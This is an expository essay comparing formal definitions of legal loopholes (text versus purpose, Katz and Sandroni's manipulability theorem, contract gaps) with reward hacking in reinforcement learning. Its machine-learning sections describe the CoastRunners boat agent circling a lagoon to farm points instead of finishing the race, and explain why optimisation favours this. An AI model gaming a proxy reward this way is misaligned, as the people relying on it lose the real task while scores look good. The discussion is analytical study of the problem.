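# Formal definitions of a legal loophole and of a hackable reward compared

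## Rules, rewards and the terms the comparison needs

In ordinary speech, a legal loophole is a way round a rule that the rule's own words leave open. A hackable reward in machine learning is similar. It is a numerical score that engineers use to train a system, and the system can do well on it while doing badly at the task the score stands for. People talked about both before anyone had defined either exactly. PCT Online's *Tax Avoidance* (2025), a practitioners' text on UK tax, calls avoidance as old as taxation, but the mathematical treatments are recent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) presents its definition of reward hacking as the first formal one. In the same year, *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (Katz and Sandroni, 2022), by a lawyer and an economist, put forward a formal model of how people get round the law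 openly and without breaking it.

### Text and purpose

A rule covers a whole class of events and exists for a reason, which Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, calls its background justification. He describes the rule as a generalization that serves this justification in most cases but not in all. One of his examples is a minimum driving age of sixteen. The justification is that only responsible people should drive, and age stands in for responsibility. Because age and responsibility don't always match, the rule excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully and allows some adults who drive badly.

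The *text* of a rule, or its letter, is what its words permit or forbid, and L is the set of acts the text permits. The *purpose* is what the rule is for, and P is the set of acts that conform to it. A prohibition is *under-inclusive* if it permits acts its purpose would forbid, so that some act is in L but not in P. It is *over-inclusive* if it forbids acts its purpose would allow, so that some act is in P but not in L. The driving age is both, and so is Schauer's other example, a restaurant's rule "No dogs allowed", which excludes a well-behaved guide dog but permits bears and pigs.

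Loopholes are like the bears and pigs that a "no dogs" rule fails to exclude. Schauer points out that an official who wants to correct the rule faces a different problem with a pig than with a guide dog. Admitting the guide dog narrows the rule, while turning away the pig extends it to something its words don't cover. Extending the rule looks like a larger claim of authority, though Schauer adds that this impression depends on which official mistakes one thinks worse.

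A rule can fit its justification loosely without being badly drafted. Schauer does not regard such rules as defective, according to Judith Wagner DeCew's review of his book on the subject. On his account, a rule in the full sense exists only where officials follow the generalization even when doing so doesn't serve its justification. He calls such a generalization entrenched. The alternative, which he calls particularistic decision-making, is for officials to treat the words as a rule of thumb and go straight to the justification whenever the two diverge. Most officials do something in between.

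### The haulier

The standard example is an invented town that charges a fee of 10 on any load over 100 kg, to make everyone who moves heavy goods pay for the road. A haulier has 150 kg to move. He can carry it in one trip and pay (w), make two trips of 75 kg and pay nothing (x), or carry it in one trip without paying (z). He could also turn down the job and take a light load of 80 kg (y).

| Act | What the haulier does | Fee paid | Does the text permit it? | Does it serve the purpose? |
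|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 150 kg in one trip, with payment | 10 | yes | yes |
| x | 150 kg in two trips of 75 kg | 0 | yes | no |
| y | a light load of 80 kg | 0 | yes | yes |
| z | 150 kg in one trip, without payment | 0 | no | no |

So L contains w, x and y, and P contains w and y. The fee's text concerns loads and its purpose concerns goods, and 150 kg of goods can be split into more than one load. Text and purpose give different results only for x. On these four acts, the rule is under-inclusive but not over-inclusive, since everything in P is also in L. A toll collector who treats the 100 kg threshold as entrenched would not charge the haulier for the two light trips, but one who treats it as a rule of thumb would.

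Acts x and z leave the town equally short of money, but lawyers treat them very differently. Act x is *avoidance*, which escapes a rule's burden without breaking its text. *Evasion* breaks the rule, usually by concealment, and z is evasion if the haulier knows what he is doing. The United Nations' *Revision of the Manual for the Negotiation of Bilateral Tax Treaties* (2011) makes a similar distinction. It describes evasion as wilful and conscious non-compliance, which can include hiding facts from the authorities, and avoidance as reducing tax by legal means. The glossary to the UK government's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) describes avoidance as working within the letter of the law but not its spirit. The glossary also has a third term, tax planning, for using a relief for the purpose that Parliament gave it.

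"Evasion" has not always meant unlawful conduct. In 1860 an English judge, Turner LJ, used it for lawful conduct and "contravention" for unlawful conduct, according to PCT Online, and judges went on calling lawful schemes evasion into the 1970s. The United Nations note includes a warning to translators that the French *évasion* means avoidance. Katz and Sandroni also use "evasion" loosely, listing it among the names for open, lawful circumvention, and their "anti-evasion rules" are rules against what tax lawyers would call avoidance.

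A more serious difficulty than vocabulary is that the set L, as defined above, follows the words of the particular rule and leaves out later corrections by anti-avoidance rules. The United Nations note describes a continuum that runs from criminal fraud, through civil fraud, to avoidance that involves no fraud but fails because a court or statute has an anti-avoidance rule against it, and finally to planning that succeeds. In the third case, the taxpayer has kept to the words of the charge and owes the tax anyway.

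### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, the *agent*, learns from rewards. Its usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Skalse and colleagues define in the standard way. At each step the environment is in some *state* and the agent takes an *action*. The environment then moves to the next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each such step. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

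One run of a policy produces a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ and their sum is the score of that run. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Since chance enters through both the policy and the environment, two runs of one policy may score differently, so what matters is the average over runs:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

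This J is the *return* of the policy: its expected total reward under a given reward function. (Skalse and colleagues keep "return" for the total of a single run and call the average the policy's value. The symbol J is the same.)

A reward function ranks all policies by J, and a second reward function in the same environment may rank them differently. The *true reward* expresses what people want from the system, and the *proxy reward* is the one that training optimizes. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives poor true reward. Roughly, a proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite order, which makes reward hacking possible but not certain.

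The best-known case is a boat-racing agent described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent learned to play the video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing.

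The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each circuit to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Skalse and colleagues call the targets "powerups" in their retelling, and the agent that circles for them has become a common example.

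Circling the lagoon can earn a higher return than finishing the course, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each circuit earns 3 points, and each later circuit counts for nine-tenths of the one before. Circling for ever then returns 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + ... = 30. If the course has 20 targets worth a point each, and each counts only once, a boat that hits them all and crosses the line earns at most 20. A training process that compares returns will favour circling because it scores higher on the proxy.

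In DeepMind's (2020) retelling of the case, the agent had an extra "shaping" reward meant to help it learn the race, but in OpenAI's own account the reward was simply the game's existing score. The proxy here was therefore a measure that was already available, much as a town that wants to charge for heavy goods will charge by the load because it can weigh a load. Nobody wrote down the true reward. To turn the aim of finishing "quickly and preferably ahead of other players" into a reward function, somebody would have to decide how many seconds a place in the race is worth. The formal definitions assume that this work has been done.

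### Why the definition matters

People define "loophole" in widely different ways, and the definition determines which cases count. According to a UC Law SF summary of her work, the tax scholar Heather Field found the word used for statutory ambiguities, breaches of the spirit of the law, favours to special interests and even ordinary tax reliefs. The Tax Foundation, an American research organization, classifies a tax break by whether its effect was intended. Some college sports teams required a "donation" from anyone who wanted season tickets, which made a sale look like a deductible gift. The foundation considers this a loophole because the charitable deduction was never meant to have this effect. It does not consider the mortgage interest deduction a loophole, because that deduction is a deliberate and well-known policy. Anyone who defines a loophole as an unfair tax break may well count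 the mortgage interest deduction as one.

Field concludes that people should drop the label. Leigh Osofsky, who reviewed her article for Jotwell in 2017, explains that calling a provision a tax loophole shows only that the speaker dislikes it, whereas calling something a "tax shelter" has consequences that someone can act on. This seems a fair complaint about political speech, but it has less force against a definition with stated conditions. Given L and P, whether x is in one and outside the other doesn't depend on how anyone feels about hauliers.

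Definitions also determine what anyone can prove. Katz and Sandroni prove that every reasonable legal system is manipulable, where a law is manipulable if adding or removing other options can make an illegal option legal. This definition doesn't mention purpose, so the theorem leaves open whether the town could reword its fee to match its purpose exactly. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomized policy is available, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only when one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. They take this to suggest that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimize, but concede that their conservative definitions weaken the conclusion. A single conflict between the two rankings makes a pair hackable, whether or not training would ever encounter it.

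Remedies differ too. PCT Online distinguishes avoidance that fails when a court applies the law correctly, which the authorities can counter through enforcement, from avoidance that succeeds, which only a change in the law can stop. More inspectors at the town gate would catch z but would not stop x. To stop x, the town has to change the rule, perhaps by charging for the total weight a haulier moves in a day, though hauliers might then spread a consignment over two days. Clark and Amodei proposed comparable changes for the boat, including learning from human demonstrations, which avoids writing a reward at all, and adding human feedback on how well each race went. Both change what the agent learns from rather than policing its behaviour in the lagoon.

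### Three questions for any definition

A definition has to say what it judges, against which standard, and who is choosing.

The thing judged might be a single act, such as x, or an act together with its alternatives. A haulier whose cart holds only 80 kg must make two trips whatever the fee is, so it would be odd to accuse him of exploiting anything, even though he does exactly what x describes. In reinforcement learning, the thing judged is usually a whole policy, or a pair of policies that two rewards rank differently.

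The standard depends on the town's purpose, which was that everyone who moves heavy goods should pay. If the purpose had instead been to keep heavy loads from cracking the road surface, two trips of 75 kg would be exactly what the town wanted, and x would move into P without any change in the rule's wording or in the act. Somebody has to say which purpose the rule has, and that person or body may have a stake in the answer. HMRC, the UK tax authority, defines the "spirit" of the law as its own interpretation of Parliament's intention. *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) illustrates the same difficulty with the football manager Alex Ferguson, who drove along the hard shoulder of a motorway with an upset stomach and escaped conviction because his lawyer argued that this was a medical emergency. Newspapers called the lawyer "Mr Loophole", but he and his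 client could reply that the exception for emergencies had worked as intended.

The last question, who is choosing, matters more for some categories than for others. Criminal tax evasion requires dishonesty, and PCT Online has a separate category for people who honestly file a wrong return. For avoidance, motive can be irrelevant. In *Hurstwood Properties v Rossendale*, the owners had granted leases only to escape business rates, and the court held that their motive was irrelevant if the leases had that effect. With a trained agent, it is not obvious where the choice lies. The researchers selected the proxy reward, a search procedure selected the policy by moving step by step towards higher proxy reward, and the policy selects actions. The boat's reward did not refer to finishing the race, so a definition that requires the chooser to know the purpose and disregard it would exclude the boat.

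## The loophole as a gap between a rule's text and its purpose

On the standard account, an act exploits a loophole when the rule's text permits it and the rule's purpose condemns it. The loopholes in a rule are then the acts that belong to L but not to P:

$$L \setminus P = \{a : a \in L \text{ and } a \notin P\}$$

In the town with the road fee, this set contains only x, the 150 kg carried in two light trips. Katz (2010) reports that people generally explain loopholes as a gap between a rule's text and its purpose, but he argues that most loopholes have nothing to do with under- or over-inclusive rules.

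### A Roman distinction

Roman lawyers made much the same distinction. *The Digest of Justinian* (1904) is C. H. Monro's translation from the emperor's sixth-century collection of legal writings. In it, the jurist Paulus says that someone who does what a statute forbids transgresses it, while someone who goes against its intention "without disobeying the actual words" commits a fraud on it. In the next passage, Ulpian defines this fraud as doing what the statute "desired should not be done, but did not actually forbid".

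In these terms, the haulier who carries 150 kg past the gate without paying (z) transgresses the town's rule, and the one who makes two light trips (x) commits a fraud on it. The word "fraud" may mislead a modern reader. Neither jurist mentions deceit, so a haulier can commit this fraud in full view of the toll collector. They don't mention motive either, so their definitions also cover a haulier who makes two trips only because his cart is small.

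Other passages in the same part of the *Digest* explain why a statute's words can differ from what its drafters intended. Julian writes that nobody can draft a statute to cover every case, and that it is enough to cover the common ones. Where the meaning of a statute is clear, he wants the magistrate to extend it to analogous cases. But he also writes that nobody can give the reason for every inherited rule, and Neratius concludes that lawyers should not inquire into those reasons, because many settled rules would otherwise be overturned. For a rule whose reason is unknown, we know L but not P, so we cannot work out L minus P.

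### Why generalizations misfit

Julian's explanation concerns rare cases, but the one in Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) also applies to everyday ones. Lawmakers choose the condition that triggers a rule, such as being a dog or weighing more than 100 kg, because it makes the thing they care about more likely. Because the condition doesn't guarantee that thing, the rule will fit some ordinary cases badly.

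The town could avoid the problem by enacting its purpose directly, as "whoever moves heavy goods shall pay a fair share". L and P would then coincide in principle, but every toll collector would have to decide what is heavy and what is fair. Schauer defends rules as a way of allocating power among decision-makers. On this view, the 100 kg threshold keeps the decision with the town, but it leaves some mismatch between L and P.

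A loophole that people use differs from an ordinary misfit because the rule itself leads people to change their behaviour. A restaurant's ban on dogs doesn't cover pigs, but it gives nobody a reason to bring one. The town's fee on heavy loads does give hauliers a reason to split them into light ones. Suppose that before the fee, 95 of every 100 heavy consignments travelled as a single load, so a threshold on loads looked like a good way to find them. Once hauliers start splitting loads to avoid the fee, the share that the threshold catches might drop to 60. The town judged the fit of its rule from people who had no reason to avoid it.

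### Gaps as ignored properties

The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin gave a more exact account of misfit in *Normative Systems* (1971). They treat a body of law as a system that assigns solutions, such as "obligatory" or "permitted", to cases, where a case is a combination of properties. Rodríguez (1999), in *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa*, explains their definitions with an example from the Argentine Civil Code. Someone in possession of another person's land transfers it to a third party, and the owner wants it back. The code's solutions depended on three properties: whether the person who transferred the land acted in good faith, whether the recipient did, and whether the recipient gave something in return. These three yes-or-no properties make eight cases, and the code provided no solution for the one in which both acted in good faith and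 the recipient gave something in return. Alchourrón and Bulygin call a case without a solution a *normative gap*.

A case is an *axiological gap* if the system gives it a solution but some property that ought to be relevant to the case is irrelevant in the system. Two cases are complementary if they differ in one property and agree in all the others. That property is relevant in the descriptive sense if the system treats the two cases differently, and in the prescriptive sense if it ought to.

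The town's fee has such a gap:

| Case | Load over 100 kg? | Whole consignment over 100 kg? | Solution under the rule | Solution the purpose requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | fee | fee |
| 2 | no | yes | no fee | fee |
| 3 | no | no | no fee | no fee |

(There is no fourth case because a load cannot weigh more than the consignment it belongs to.) Cases 2 and 3 differ only in the weight of the whole consignment, which should affect the fee but does not. Since the rule depends only on the load, it treats them as a single case, "load of 100 kg or less", which includes both the ordinary light load (y) and the split consignment (x). The axiological gap lies in this single case, which the rule ought to divide, while L minus P is the set of acts on the wrong side of that division.

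Some axiological gaps are not loopholes. Alchourrón and Bulygin's example is a 1927 German case in which a doctor performed an abortion to save a woman whose pregnancy had made her suicidal. The penal code punished abortion whatever the reason. The court acquitted the doctor by stretching an article on necessity, which in Alchourrón and Bulygin's view covered only danger to the person acting or to a relative. They conclude that the code had a clear solution, which the court thought unjust. The law forbade something it should have allowed, so the act was in P but not in L, which is the reverse of what a loophole requires.

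Alchourrón and Bulygin treat the question of which properties ought to count as a value judgement. Rodríguez replies that the answer can also be a factual claim about the values the lawmaker took for granted. A law in Bologna imposed the severest punishment on anyone who shed blood in the streets, and the jurist Pufendorf held that it didn't apply to a surgeon who opened the veins of someone who had collapsed in a fit. Pufendorf need not have been putting forward his own values, since the lawmaker would presumably have agreed. But Rodríguez also warns that jurists often present their own values as the lawmaker's, because it is hard to prove what a lawmaker would have done. P can therefore stand for the lawmaker's purpose or for the one a critic prefers, and a charge of exploiting a loophole may be plausible on only one of these readings.

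### A model of lists and silence

Two formal models treat loopholes as arising from what drafters fail to foresee. *Loopholes* (Chung and Fortnow, 2016) opens with James Iredell, later a Supreme Court justice, who in 1788 opposed adding a list of rights to the American Constitution. He argued that readers would infer that the government could impair any right not on the list.

The model is a game between a legislator and a judge, who interprets his law long after his death. There are very many good acts and either one or two bad ones, with equal probability. The legislator has thought of only one or two acts. His law must include a sentence that makes unfair acts illegal, and he can add a list of particular acts. The judge then gets a case, which is equally likely to concern a good act or a bad one. If the act is on the list, she must follow the list. If not, she can rule it legal or illegal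 at once, or she can spend effort on a fairness test that gives the right answer with probability p.

An example with invented numbers shows how the loophole arises. Let p be 0.95, and let the effort of the test be as bad for the judge as a 0.20 chance of making a mistake. Under the one-sentence law, the act before her is as likely to be bad as good, so a guess would be wrong half the time. She prefers the test, because its 0.05 chance of error and its effort are together as bad as a 0.25 chance of a mistake. Now suppose the legislator has thought of only one bad act and lists it. At most one bad act remains off the list, and the chance that an unlisted act is bad drops below 0.25. The judge therefore permits unlisted acts without testing them.

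The legislator does better to leave out the one bad act he knows about, even if listing it takes almost no effort. There is an even chance that a second bad act exists, and if it does, it comes before the judge a quarter of the time. The list therefore leads to a wrong ruling with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125, compared with 0.05 under the one-sentence law.

Chung and Fortnow call this outcome a loophole equilibrium, although the legislator keeps silent to avoid a loophole. The loophole is the protection that the longer law would have given to the second bad act. They prove that this is the only equilibrium for some values of the test's accuracy and cost. They also prove that the legislator cannot avoid this outcome by stating in the law that his list is incomplete. A legislator who had thought of more acts would gain from adding the same statement, so the judge learns nothing from it.

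The result complicates the definition of L. Neither law mentions the second bad act, yet the judge permits it under one and will probably forbid it under the other. In this case, what the text permits depends on the rest of the law as well as on the words that apply to the act. The result also means that more detail can make a law worse. By contrast, in an earlier model by Jehiel and Newman, as Chung and Fortnow describe it, loopholes come from contracts with too little detail to deter cheating.

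### The J. Crew contract

The second model comes from contract law. Ayotte and Badawi (2023), in *Loopholes in Complex Contracts*, define a loophole as an unanticipated mistake that one party can exploit. Their main example is a $1.5 billion loan that the American clothing company J. Crew renegotiated in 2014, with its trademarks as part of the collateral. The agreement, which Ayotte and Badawi put at 87,000 words, contained 21 kinds of permission in its section on investments. One permission allowed the company to invest $150 million in a subsidiary that did not guarantee the loan. Another allowed such a subsidiary to pass on what it had received, and was originally meant to help the company invest overseas without exposing the profits to US tax. In 2016 J. Crew claimed that permissions of this kind together let it move $250 million of trademarks into a subsidiary not bound by the lenders'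 restrictions. It then used the trademarks to secure other debt.

In the model, an agent makes 50 moves on a board of 100 squares, some of which hold investment opportunities. A good investment adds 10 points to the contract's score and a bad one subtracts 40. The contract has 128 terms, one for each situation the agent can meet, and each term either orders a move or gives the agent autonomy. With autonomy, the agent takes any opportunity on its square and otherwise heads for the nearest one. The contract has no direct way to separate good opportunities from bad, so it can only benefit from a pattern on the board, where a bad opportunity usually sits just east of a good one.

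The simulation evolves contracts with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates biological reproduction. It starts with 200 random contracts. Each new contract combines terms from two earlier ones, and higher-scoring contracts are more likely to be chosen for this. Occasionally a term changes at random. Ayotte and Badawi chose this method because lawyers rarely draft from scratch and tend to reuse terms that have worked before.

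Early contracts keep the agent from wandering. Later ones let it explore, because they have become better at steering it away from bad investments. One term is especially important for this. It applies when the agent stands on an opportunity with no others next to it, which usually means that the agent has already taken the good half of a pair and has reached the bad half. Ayotte and Badawi changed this blocking term to autonomy and compared the average scores over 100 runs:

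| | Generation 50 | Generation 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Different squares visited | 12.9 | 20.2 |
| Good investments | 1.32 | 2.95 |
| Bad investments | 0.098 | 0.190 |
| Score | 9.3 | 21.9 |
| Score with the blocking term set to autonomy | −9.2 | −22.6 |

The same mistake loses 18.5 points in the earlier contracts and 44.5 in the later ones. Ayotte and Badawi also changed each term of a median contract to autonomy, one at a time, and found that the number of changes causing a loss of more than 5 points grew over the generations. Contracts that perform better are more vulnerable to a mistake because they use more of their terms and allow more activity.

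This measures exposure to mistakes, not L minus P. If P contains only good investments, the 0.190 bad investments that an average late contract allows are already permitted acts that defeat its purpose, but Ayotte and Badawi do not count them as loopholes. They create loopholes by altering a term, whereas J. Crew's lenders lost collateral under the words they had signed. No one in the model searches the contract for openings or tries to foresee them. Ayotte and Badawi acknowledge the lack of foresight and expect real lawyers to prevent some of the damage. Still, the model measures how much harm a gap does, which the set definition leaves out. J. Crew could move "only" $250 million because other terms capped its investments. High-yield bonds typically have no such caps, so the same clause would be more dangerous in them.

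### When an act exploits the gap

L minus P also includes the two trips of the haulier whose cart holds only 80 kg, although he isn't exploiting anything. He differs from a haulier who splits a load to save the fee in that the rule did not affect his choice.

Suppose each trip costs 4 in time and fodder. A haulier with a large cart pays 14 for one heavy trip, including the fee of 10, and 8 for two light ones, so he splits the load. Without the fee, one trip would cost 4 and he would not split it. The haulier with the small cart makes two trips either way. If each trip cost 12, the haulier with the large cart would make one heavy trip for 22 rather than two light ones for 24. The gap would still exist, but nobody would use it.

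So a person exploits a loophole if his act is in L minus P and he would have acted differently without the rule's burden. Both conditions are necessary. A haulier who turns down the heavy job because of the fee and carries 80 kg instead (y) meets the second condition but not the first, because his act is consistent with the rule's purpose.

This definition doesn't require the haulier to know the rule's purpose. He might sincerely believe that the town wants lighter loads to protect the road surface, and split his consignment to save money and be a good citizen. He would still be using the gap, but it would be unfair to accuse him of bad faith. Anyone who wants "loophole" to imply bad faith has to add a condition about knowledge. Neither the Roman definitions nor Alchourrón and Bulygin's contain one.

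### Exemptions and omissions

Suppose the town lets seed grain through free at any weight, to support local farms. If P reflects only the aim of making everyone who moves heavy goods pay, a farmer with 150 kg of seed counts as exploiting a loophole, which is plainly wrong. P has to reflect all the town's aims, including helping farmers.

If P includes whatever the town deliberately allowed, it includes foolish exemptions and ones that somebody lobbied for, so L minus P contains only what the town failed to consider. Alchourrón and Bulygin make the same distinction. If a lawmaker considers every property that should count and still chooses a bad solution, they hold that the law has a defect but not a gap.

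The same provision can be an exemption when used one way and a loophole when used another. J. Crew's lenders agreed to permit overseas investment but did not foresee that the company would use this permission to remove their collateral. The definition therefore has to apply to acts, or to uses of a provision, and not to provisions as a whole.

A plain omission differs from both when it leaves the law without an answer. In the Argentine case neither the owner nor the buyer could point to a rule in the code that gave him the land, whereas J. Crew could point to a clause. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen argued that the law always has an answer, since whatever it doesn't prohibit is permitted. Alchourrón and Bulygin reply, as Rodríguez reports, that "permitted" has two meanings. An act is negatively permitted if no rule prohibits it, and positively permitted if some rule permits it. In the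 negative sense Kelsen's principle is trivially true and closes no gaps. In the positive sense it holds only if the legal system has a rule that protects people in doing whatever the law hasn't prohibited. The haulier's two light trips are at least negatively permitted, but whether he can rely on this depends on whether the town also has a rule limiting toll collectors to the charges the text specifies.

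An omission can also be deliberate. Chung and Fortnow retell a classroom story about an economist who wrote an extremely detailed contract for a new house but forgot to mention the roof. The roof leaked, and he lost in court. The judge reasoned that someone so thorough must have thought about a leaky roof and accepted it. Chung and Fortnow call this inference an awareness check and find it in real cases. In 1892 the US Supreme Court considered a statute that barred bringing in foreigners under contract to work. The statute made exceptions for actors, singers and domestic servants, among others, but not for pastors. The court still ruled for a New York church that had hired an English pastor. On Chung and Fortnow's charitable reading, the justices concluded that the legislators had simply not thought of pastors. If the town's rule covered sledges, barrows and pack animals in detail, its silence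 about split loads would look more like an exemption than an oversight.

All these distinctions assume that people agree on what the text covers. Guastini (2020), in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin*, argues that even the difference between normative and axiological gaps depends on interpretation: a case that has no solution on one reading of a law has a bad solution on another. The English case of Garner v Burr (1951), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses, raises the same problem for L. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle without pneumatic tyres on a road. Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. On their reading he had found a loophole, since one aim of the rule was to protect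 road surfaces. The appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, so he had committed an ordinary offence.

The appeal judges used the rule's purpose to decide what the word covered. If courts could do this without limit, L would shrink until it contained nothing outside P, and no rule would have loopholes. The standard account therefore works only if words have some meaning that a rule's purpose cannot override.

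## The loophole as a result of legality depending on the available options

Leo Katz disagrees with the standard account of where loopholes come from. In *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), he argues that all legal rules are like voting rules, and that a lawyer who exploits a loophole is doing what a member of parliament does when they use their control over the order of votes to defeat a bill that most members support. If he is right, better drafting would not remove most loopholes.

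### Katz's case against the gap account

Katz gives three counterexamples to the gap account in *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post written when his book *Why the Law Is So Perverse* (2011) came out. One comes from religious law. Jesuits advised a man who wanted to fight a duel, which his church prohibited, to tell his opponent where and when he would be taking a walk. If the opponent then attacked him, he would only be defending himself. Believers who may not lend at interest buy a valuable object from the borrower, who agrees to buy it back later at a higher price. Katz says the gap account implies that these people are exploiting God's failure to word his commandments tightly, which is clearly not how they see it.

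Another example is dictatorship. In the early 1980s, Poles protested against the suppression of the trade union Solidarity by strolling along the main promenade during the official news broadcast with their hats on backwards. The government wasn't bound by the rule of law and could have punished them whatever the wording of its rules, but it didn't know how to respond. The last example is private conscience. Katz finds it easier to mislead people than to lie to them, although no legislature drafted a rule against deception that left out misleading.

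These examples show that people get round rules even without a careless legislator. They are a weaker objection to the definition of a loophole as an act in L but not in P, since that definition doesn't depend on how the gap arose. A person who refuses to make false statements because he thinks deception is wrong has a rule with a text and a purpose, and a misleading truth satisfies the text but not the purpose. The Polish case may show only that a government looks ridiculous when it arrests people for their hats. The religious case is harder to answer, because an omniscient lawgiver would have foreseen the dodge. But a believer who reasons this way will probably conclude that God permits it, and then the act is in P and isn't a loophole under the gap account.

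### A vote that depends on its agenda

Katz's own explanation starts from voting. Philosophical Disquisitions retells an example from his book about a law school whose professors were late with their marking. Someone proposed a fine of €100 a day. The worst procrastinator on the faculty asked around and found three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
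| Radicals | €1,000 fine | €100 fine | no fine |
| Moderates | €100 fine | no fine | €1,000 fine |
| Conservatives | no fine | €1,000 fine | €100 fine |

In a straight vote, the €100 fine would have beaten no fine, with the radicals and moderates in favour. The procrastinator therefore proposed that the faculty first vote on raising the fine to €1,000. The radicals and conservatives voted for the increase. The faculty then voted on whether to introduce the €1,000 fine, and the moderates and conservatives rejected it. The school ended up with no fine, although two-thirds of its professors preferred the €100 fine.

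Each professor has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle: €1,000 beats €100, €100 beats no fine, and no fine beats €1,000. This is the voting paradox associated with the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved more generally that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless it follows one person's ranking. One condition is that the group's ranking of two options should not depend on a third, as the outcome for the €100 fine did.

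Katz argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Real Reason for Loopholes* that an amendment designed to sink a bill feels like a loophole but doesn't exploit any difference between the letter and the spirit of the voting rules. He also doubts that it frustrates what the voters really want. A majority preferred the €100 fine to no fine, but another majority preferred a €1,000 fine.

Katz extends the argument from voting to law by treating the principles behind a legal doctrine as voters. The law of self-defence combines the principle that people may stand up for their rights with the principle that force must be proportionate. If a man's only options are to kill his attacker or to die, both are legal. If he can also retreat safely, most legal systems forbid him to kill. The option of retreat changes the legal relation between killing and dying, much as the €1,000 fine changed the outcome for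 the €100 fine. Someone who wants to kill an enemy lawfully can therefore provoke him in a place with no way out.

Reviewers of the book liked the comparison but questioned how exact it was. Huang (2013) complained that Katz never states exactly how Arrow's theorem relates to loopholes. Levmore, in *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, pointed out that a single decision-maker, unlike a group of voters, could score each option and so stay consistent. The model Katz later built with the economist Alvaro Sandroni deals with both complaints.

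### Law as a choice function

Katz and Sandroni, in a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, model the law as a choice function C. It takes a menu, the set of options open to a person, and returns the legal options on that menu. Every menu has at least one legal option.

The main example is duress, a defence for people who commit a crime under threat of serious injury. It does not cover threats to property. Suppose that gangsters want a man's help with a bank robbery, and that he has spent years writing a manuscript. Let x now stand for helping in the robbery, y for suffering severe pain and z for losing the manuscript.

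| Menu | Legal options | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x and y | Duress excuses the robbery, but he may also refuse and suffer |
| y, z | y and z | The choice affects only him |
| x, z | z | A threat to property does not excuse the robbery |
| x, y, z | y and z | He can avoid both the pain and the robbery by giving up the manuscript |

Helping in the robbery is illegal when all three options are available, but becomes legal if z, the option involving the manuscript, is removed. A man who wanted to take part could therefore put his manuscript where neither he nor the gangsters could reach it, leaving only the pain and the robbery as options.

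This is *manipulation by contraction*. A law is manipulable by contraction if there is a menu N and a smaller menu M contained in it such that an option is illegal in N but legal in M, and at least one option that was legal in N is still in M, as y is here. Without that last condition, almost every law would count as manipulable, because if a person removed all his legal options, C would have to make one of the others legal.

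Katz and Sandroni find the same pattern in asylum and bankruptcy law. A visitor to the United States from a dictatorship may go home and live quietly, or go home and be a dissident, but he may not stay. If he publicly criticizes his government while abroad, he can no longer go home and live quietly, and staying becomes legal. A debtor must pay his creditors out of the assets they can reach. Once he turns those assets into exempt ones, such as a pension, he may lawfully leave the debt unpaid.

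*Manipulation by expansion* works by adding an option. A law is manipulable in this way if an option in M is illegal there but legal in the larger menu N. The new option only has to be available; the person doesn't have to take it. Huang borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest offered a small or a medium slice of cake takes the small one, because taking the medium one would look greedy. When the host remembers that there is also a large slice, the guest feels free to take the medium one.

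A law is *manipulable* if it is open to contraction, to expansion or to both, and *extremely manipulable* if it is open to both.

### Why only a ranking is safe

The Manipulation Theorem identifies the laws that are not manipulable. They are exactly the laws that a single ranking of all possible options could generate, where the highest-ranked options on any menu are legal and the rest are illegal. Ties are allowed. If u(a) is the position of option a in the ranking, with higher numbers for higher positions, then for every menu M

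$$a \in C(M) \iff u(a) \ge u(b) \text{ for every } b \in M$$

No ranking of the options generates the duress law. When x and y are the only options, both are legal, so they would have to tie. The same is true of y and z, so x and z would have to tie as well. But when x and z are the only options, only z is legal, so z would have to rank above x.

The theorem restates a result that Sen proved in 1971 about consistent choice. One direction is easy to check. If a ranking generates the law, an option at the top of a large menu is also at the top of any smaller menu that contains it, so enlarging a menu never makes an illegal option legal. Shrinking a menu doesn't either, as long as some option b from the top of the large menu remains. Any option at the top of the small menu then ranks as high as b, so it was already legal in the large menu.

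For the other direction, suppose that a law is not manipulable, and let a rank at least as high as b if a is legal when a and b are the only options. To be a ranking, this relation must be transitive, meaning that if a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a ranks at least as high as c. At least one of a, b and c is legal when all three are available.

- If c is legal, then b must be legal too. Otherwise, removing a would make b legal while c was still available, which is contraction.
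- If b is legal, then a must be legal too, for the same reason with c removed.
- So a is legal among the three in every case. It must also be legal against c alone, since otherwise adding b would make it legal, which is expansion.

A similar argument shows that the legal options on any menu are the ones at the top of this ranking.

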